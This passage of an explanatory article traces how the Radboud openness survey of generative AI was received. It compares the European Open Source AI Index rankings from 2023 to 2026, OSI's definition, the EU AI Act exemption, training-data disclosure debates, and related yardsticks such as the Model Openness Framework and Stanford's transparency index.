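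The 2024 paper also covers six image generators, with OpenAI's DALL-E as the closed reference point. Since most image generators have no instruction tuning, the paper replaces the two features that cover it with others on watermarking and filtering users' prompts. Stable Diffusion was clearly the most open, and several of the others built on it. Outsiders had been able to audit only Stable Diffusion's training data, where they found legal problems and deeply disturbing content. This is good evidence for the 2023 paper's argument that open data makes a system accountable, though it also shows why a company might prefer to keep its data private.

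### The ranking in 2026

On 27 August 2026, the European Open Source AI Index ranked 123 systems. YuLan-Mini was first, Apertus (from the Swiss AI Initiative) second, BLOOMZ third and OLMo fourth. mT0 was sixth and Open Assistant ninth. Both leaders of the 2023 survey were still in the top ten, though the index covered eight times as many systems.

This is partly because a chatbot from early 2023 may be outdated, but its published data and code are still public. It is also because few developers have tried to be more open. Those who try don't necessarily attract users. When the Index added YuLan-Mini in May 2025, all versions of the model together had fewer than 150 downloads a month.

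A separate measure has similar leaders. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an openness index scored from 0 to 100, with OLMo first at 89. By mid-2026, Apertus had tied with OLMo, while OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were last at 6 (Artificial Analysis, *Openness Index*).

Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, came last in the European ranking. Proton described Lumo's code as "fully open source", but Dingemanse (2025) found nothing open about it. Proton replied that Lumo was a service, not a model, and that it used open models, including OLMo. Dingemanse answered that the only open code he and his colleagues could find was for the mobile and web apps, and that Proton did not disclose its instructions to the models or how it chose which one would handle a query.

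Dingemanse is right that a user can't know which model is answering. But Proton also has a point, and Dingemanse accepts that Lumo may not be unified enough as a system to belong in the Index. The 2023 survey would probably have left Lumo out because it is too poorly documented. Lumo's last place is good evidence of open-washing, but a poor guide to how open models are.

### Have large companies become more open?

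The European Open Source AI Index rates each family of models by its most recent version, according to the Index's contributor guide in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*. Readers can therefore compare its August 2026 ratings with a list it published in July 2025.

| Family | July 2025, of 99 | August 2026, of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, then V3.2 | 23rd | 74th |
| Mistral Large 2, then Large 3 | 42nd | 96th |
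| Zhipu's GLM-4, then GLM-5 | 43rd | 88th |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 54th | 118th |
| Cohere's Command R, then Command A | 71st | 121st |
| Tencent's Hunyuan, then a smaller version | 94th | 57th |
| Google's Gemma 3 (same model) | 60th | 83rd |
| Meta's Llama 4 (same model) | 63rd | 86th |

Exact rankings mean little because long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, which almost certainly indicates tied scores. Mistral Large 3 is in one such stretch, from 90th to 101st. The Index also dropped two features between the two dates, the package and the API, and companies often provide an API.

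For now, the latest flagships of several large developers look less open than their predecessors. Mistral fell from 42% of the way down the list to 78%, DeepSeek from 23% to 60% and Qwen from 55% to 96%. New entrants and new criteria are unlikely to account for drops of that size, because Gemma 3 and Llama 4, which did not change, slipped only from a little over 60% to just under 70%. Some of the newer models may move back up, since papers and documentation can follow a release by months.

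Meta's models have become slightly more open, from a very low starting point. In the last live table, Llama 2 Chat scored 3.0, Llama 3 scored 2.5 and Llama 3.1 scored 4.0. The Index places Llama 4 a little above all three. OpenAI, which was the survey's example of a closed company in 2023, has improved more. Its open-weight model, GPT OSS, is now in 61st place, above the main models of Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

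Big companies can be much more open when they choose to be. AMD's Instella ranks 11th, and Meta has a speech recogniser in 16th place and a small language model, MobileLLM, in 17th. Nvidia's Llama Nemotron is 38th even though it builds on a Llama model, and Artificial Analysis gave another Nvidia model 67 out of 100 for releasing its training datasets, tools and detailed reports. None of these is a flagship chatbot, however. For the best-known models, companies have become more willing to publish weights since 2023 but hardly more willing to disclose the training data. Dingemanse reports that Mistral and others have stopped calling their models "open source" and now call them "open weights".

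## How was the paper received, and what was built on it?

In October 2023, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse presented the survey in one of the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s webinars on how to define open-source AI. Liesenfeld and colleagues called BLOOMZ "a paragon of openness" and reported that Llama 2 was the least open of the "open" models. They proposed breaking a system into its parts as a general way to decide what "open" means in AI. The OSI later chose a different kind of definition.

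Four months after the webinar, the survey reached a policy audience. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics gathered more than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society to discuss openness in AI. In a summary of the meeting, *Technical Readout*, Marda (2024) sorted the existing approaches into three groups, placing Solaiman's work under gradients, OSI's under binary definitions, and the 2023 paper under "criteria scoring". Stanford University's transparency index was in the same group as the paper because both give a system a number. The label fits the paper's openness score better than the graded judgements the score is based on.

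Scholars who adopted or disputed the method mostly worked from the 2024 paper. Paris and Rismani cite the 2023 paper only to show that developers call many models "open", and direct their criticism of checklists at the 2024 paper. Batlle-Roca and colleagues adapted the 2024 version and mention the 2023 one as earlier work. As a result, Lopez, who co-wrote only the 2023 paper, gets less credit than she is due for a method she helped devise.

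Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, list the 2024 framework among the alternatives to a binary definition of openness, but they want a broader idea of openness than any of these offers. They compared 98 concepts, including open education and open science, from many disciplines and found that several involve outsiders in the work. AI frameworks usually treat such collaboration as a benefit of openness rather than a requirement. They cite BigScience, which made BLOOMZ, as an example of collaboration done well. BLOOMZ scores high on openness because of what BigScience published, and would have scored the same if one company had built it in private and then released everything.

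### The 2024 paper and the EU AI Act

The 2024 paper added a legal argument. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, was close to adoption, and its draft exempted providers of open-source models from documenting in detail how they had trained, tested and evaluated them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that every developer would want open-source status and that companies would lobby over the criteria for it. If the licence were the only criterion, a company could release its weights, the part of a model that is hardest to interpret, under an approved licence and keep the rest secret.

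Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared open-washing to what happened to fair-trade coffee. The fair-trade movement first won better terms for farmers and labourers. Within a decade, Starbucks and Nestlé were using the idea for marketing, and sociological research found that such companies co-opt a movement mainly by weakening its standards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared that open licensing could lose its meaning in the same way. They also argued that open-washing draws funding away from smaller, truly open projects, which is plausible but harder to show.

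The final Act kept the exemption, but the licence is not the only test. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that the licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and that the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that withholds any of these four rights does not qualify. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the provider also must not monetise the model, and the guidelines are not legally binding but form the basis for enforcement.

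A provider that qualifies does not have to write the technical documentation meant for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, even if it is open source.

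The conditions for the exemption do not include disclosure of training data or training code, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main warning holds. Phi 3 Instruct, with its open licence and undisclosed training data, is roughly the kind of model that benefits. The 2024 paper was wrong, however, to say that open providers would publish a summary of their training content "instead" of the documentation, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish that summary, open or not. The exemption therefore mainly deprives regulators and downstream companies of information, not the public.

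### Should openness be a yes-or-no question?

Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, wrote in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that the definition "must be binary", as it is for software. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that this is because people either have the freedom to use, study, modify and pass on a system or they don't. On this view, a model with an ethical or commercial restriction on its use is not even partly open source.

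A yes-or-no answer is also easier to apply. A regulator has to decide whether a provider is exempt, and a public buyer whether a bid qualifies. Neither can decide from an openness score of 7.5 until somebody chooses a threshold. Combating open-washing was also among the aims of OSI's definition, along with informing regulators, according to Maffulli (2025) in *What is Open Source AI*.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a licence and its definition give corporate lobbies "a single pressure point". They would start from graded judgements and simplify only as far as a decision requires. The judgements can be combined into a score, the scores can be grouped into bands like those on EU energy labels, and a regulator can set a cutoff between open and closed. Each step discards information, but anyone who wants to challenge the result can still check the evidence.

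That answers the objection that a graded measure is useless in law. But if the cutoff applied to the total score, high scores on some features could make up for low scores on others, so a model like Phi 3 Instruct could pass a low cutoff without disclosing any training data. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum for each essential feature. Companies would also lobby over the cutoff and the weighting.

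The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition comes close to doing this. OSI's board approved version 1.0 in October 2024, four months after the 2024 paper came out. According to the summary in OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, developers must provide the weights, the code for training and data preparation, and either the complete training data or enough detail to reproduce it. The criticism of licence-only tests applies much more to the AI Act's exemption than to this definition.

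The two approaches also agree about most models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers who tested the definition passed OLMo, Amber and Pythia and failed Llama 2, Phi-2 and Mixtral, much as the Radboud ranking would suggest. BLOOM is the notable exception. It would probably have passed with a different licence, but OSI rejects the use restrictions in BLOOM's RAIL licence. Dingemanse argued on the forum that such a licence should count towards openness, or at least not necessarily against it, which is a disagreement with OSI about values.

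A binary definition still requires judgement. While the definition was a draft, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* reported that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence, because its makers had shared too little about their data. The FAQ for version 1.0, however, lists Falcon among the models that would probably pass if their licences changed.

Two years on, few have adopted the definition. The analyst firm RedMonk called its adoption "minimal" in 2026 and concluded that open-source AI would have to be defined along a spectrum. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* also welcomes a framework that treats openness as a gradient. The Radboud team shares credit for the idea and its spread with Solaiman, who had already published her own gradient.

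### Must developers release their training data?

Training data caused more debate than anything else while OSI was drafting its definition. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider full disclosure key to meaningful openness, and Dingemanse warned on the forum that a definition vague about data could be "toothless". They accept that experts should sometimes inspect a dataset privately first, for instance if it may contain images of child sexual abuse. But they think a company should still disclose the data once its system is ready for use.

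OSI objected that a duty to release every dataset would make a model's open-source status depend on where and when its data can legally be shared. The Pile appears to be legal to share in Japan, but its status in the EU is unclear, so a model trained on it might be open source only in Japan. If a court later forced the dataset offline, the model might stop being open source, and it is unclear what would happen to the applications built on it. Some methods never create a dataset that anyone could release. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on data that stays with its various owners. OSI added that developers who publish their sources are easier to sue than rivals who may have used the same material in secret.

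Version 1.0 therefore distinguishes four kinds of data:

- **Open data**, which others may copy and share, must be shared.
- **Public data**, which others can inspect online, requires full details of where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, including data for sale, requires the same details.
- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records, requires a description detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

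Batlle-Roca and colleagues note that some advocates of open data regard these exceptions as a form of open-washing. A company could call its data unshareable merely because sharing is inconvenient, so the exceptions are reasonable only if somebody checks such claims. OSI reviews legal documents and leaves the checking of individual AI systems to others.

 The Radboud judgements can help here, since they do concern named models.

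OSI is stricter in one respect, because it requires developers to share whatever data they lawfully can. The Radboud researchers have rated data "open" even when developers only described it well.

### Two other yardsticks

Two other measures often appear beside the Radboud one, but they answer different questions.

| Measure | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live table and Index | What developers have published about one system | Graded judgements and a ranking |
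| OSI's definition | Whether people can freely use, study, modify and share a system | Yes or no |
| Model Openness Framework | Which of 17 components a release includes, and under what licences | One of three classes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What a company discloses about its flagship model and its own practices | A score out of 100 |

The Model Openness Framework comes from a group at the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) lists its three classes, from Class III (Open Model) through Class II (Open Tooling) to Class I (Open Science). Developers move up by releasing more components under open licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports the view that these classes are more meaningful than a calculated index because they show developers what to release next.

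However, the class names can make models sound more open than they are. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites a model that counted as a Class III "Open Model" in January 2025 although its developer had not disclosed the training data. A company could advertise that label truthfully and still mislead people who don't know that it is the lowest class.

The 100 indicators in Stanford's index cover much more than a model's release, including how a company acquired its data, how much energy it used, and how people use the finished model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies did disclose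 less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it had used for training.

Companies that release their models' weights can score lower on Stanford's transparency index than companies that don't. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all release the weights of their flagship models, averaged 30. The four companies in the same middle group with closed flagships, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged about 40, a figure calculated from the published group averages. Someone who wants to run a model independently would still prefer the first three. Stanford's index is better for learning how a company behaves, and the Radboud measure is better for learning what one can inspect or reuse.

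### From live table to Index

The live table eventually became too large for most readers. On 24 February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) replaced it with the European Open Source AI Index. They explained that people often want help with a particular choice, such as a model to use in education. The Index lets them search, filter and compare models side by side, and offers written guides. It also covers systems that generate images, code, video and audio. In April 2025 the team added three performance classes to give users some idea of a model's capability, which the 2023 survey left out.

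The team also uses the European Open Source AI Index to examine individual claims. In its articles, the team has criticised the German project OpenGPT-X for falling short of its own promises and traced open-washing back to BERT, a language model that Google marketed as open source in 2018. A small group of academics and community members maintains the Index, and parts of it are out of date. The project description still includes the complaint that the AI Act does not specify how open-source licences relate to openness, although the Commission's guidelines now specify this.

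### MusGO, an adaptation for music

The most thorough adaptation by another team is MusGO, from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Batlle-Roca and colleagues removed the features on instruction tuning, which did not suit music models, and revised the rest after surveying researchers. MusGO has eight essential categories, graded as open, partial or closed, and five desirable ones, which a model either has or lacks. The team added categories for how developers evaluate a model and for a web page with sound examples.

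They also used a more careful procedure than the Radboud papers describe. One author judged each model against a checklist, two others reviewed the verdicts, and the three discussed any disagreements. This should catch some errors before publication, though the three did not rate the models independently.

The data problem is worse in music, because rights holders own most recordings. MusGO therefore takes much the same approach as OSI and rates training data as fully open if the law prevents its release but the developers disclose all their sources. Even under this rule, only one of 16 models, Stable Audio Open, earned the top rating for data. Six of the 16 came with neither source code nor weights.

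Batlle-Roca and colleagues point out that training data may matter less for models small enough to train on a personal computer, since musicians can use their own recordings. *MusGU+* (2026) considers the musician's perspective and observes that two models can look similar in MusGO even when one is much easier to use.

### What policy writers recommend

The Radboud work has had less influence on some policy proposals that could have used it. Mitchell Baker's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) sets out how the EU should support open-source AI but mentions neither the 2023 paper nor the Index. Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, would make OSI's definition the minimum for public funding, mainly because it is already widely understood. Projects would receive more money and computing power for reaching higher classes of the Model Openness Framework, or for meeting the Digital Public Goods Alliance's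 standard, which requires all training data to be available.

Baker wants the EU to apply published criteria to systems that claim the AI Act's exemptions, and she calls for "explicit openness scoring" in public procurement. Her plan combines a binary test with degrees of openness, so the two sides' positions are easier to reconcile than they make them sound. It also depends on someone examining individual models, which OSI declines to do. Baker does not say who should do the scoring or how, although the Index already does something similar.
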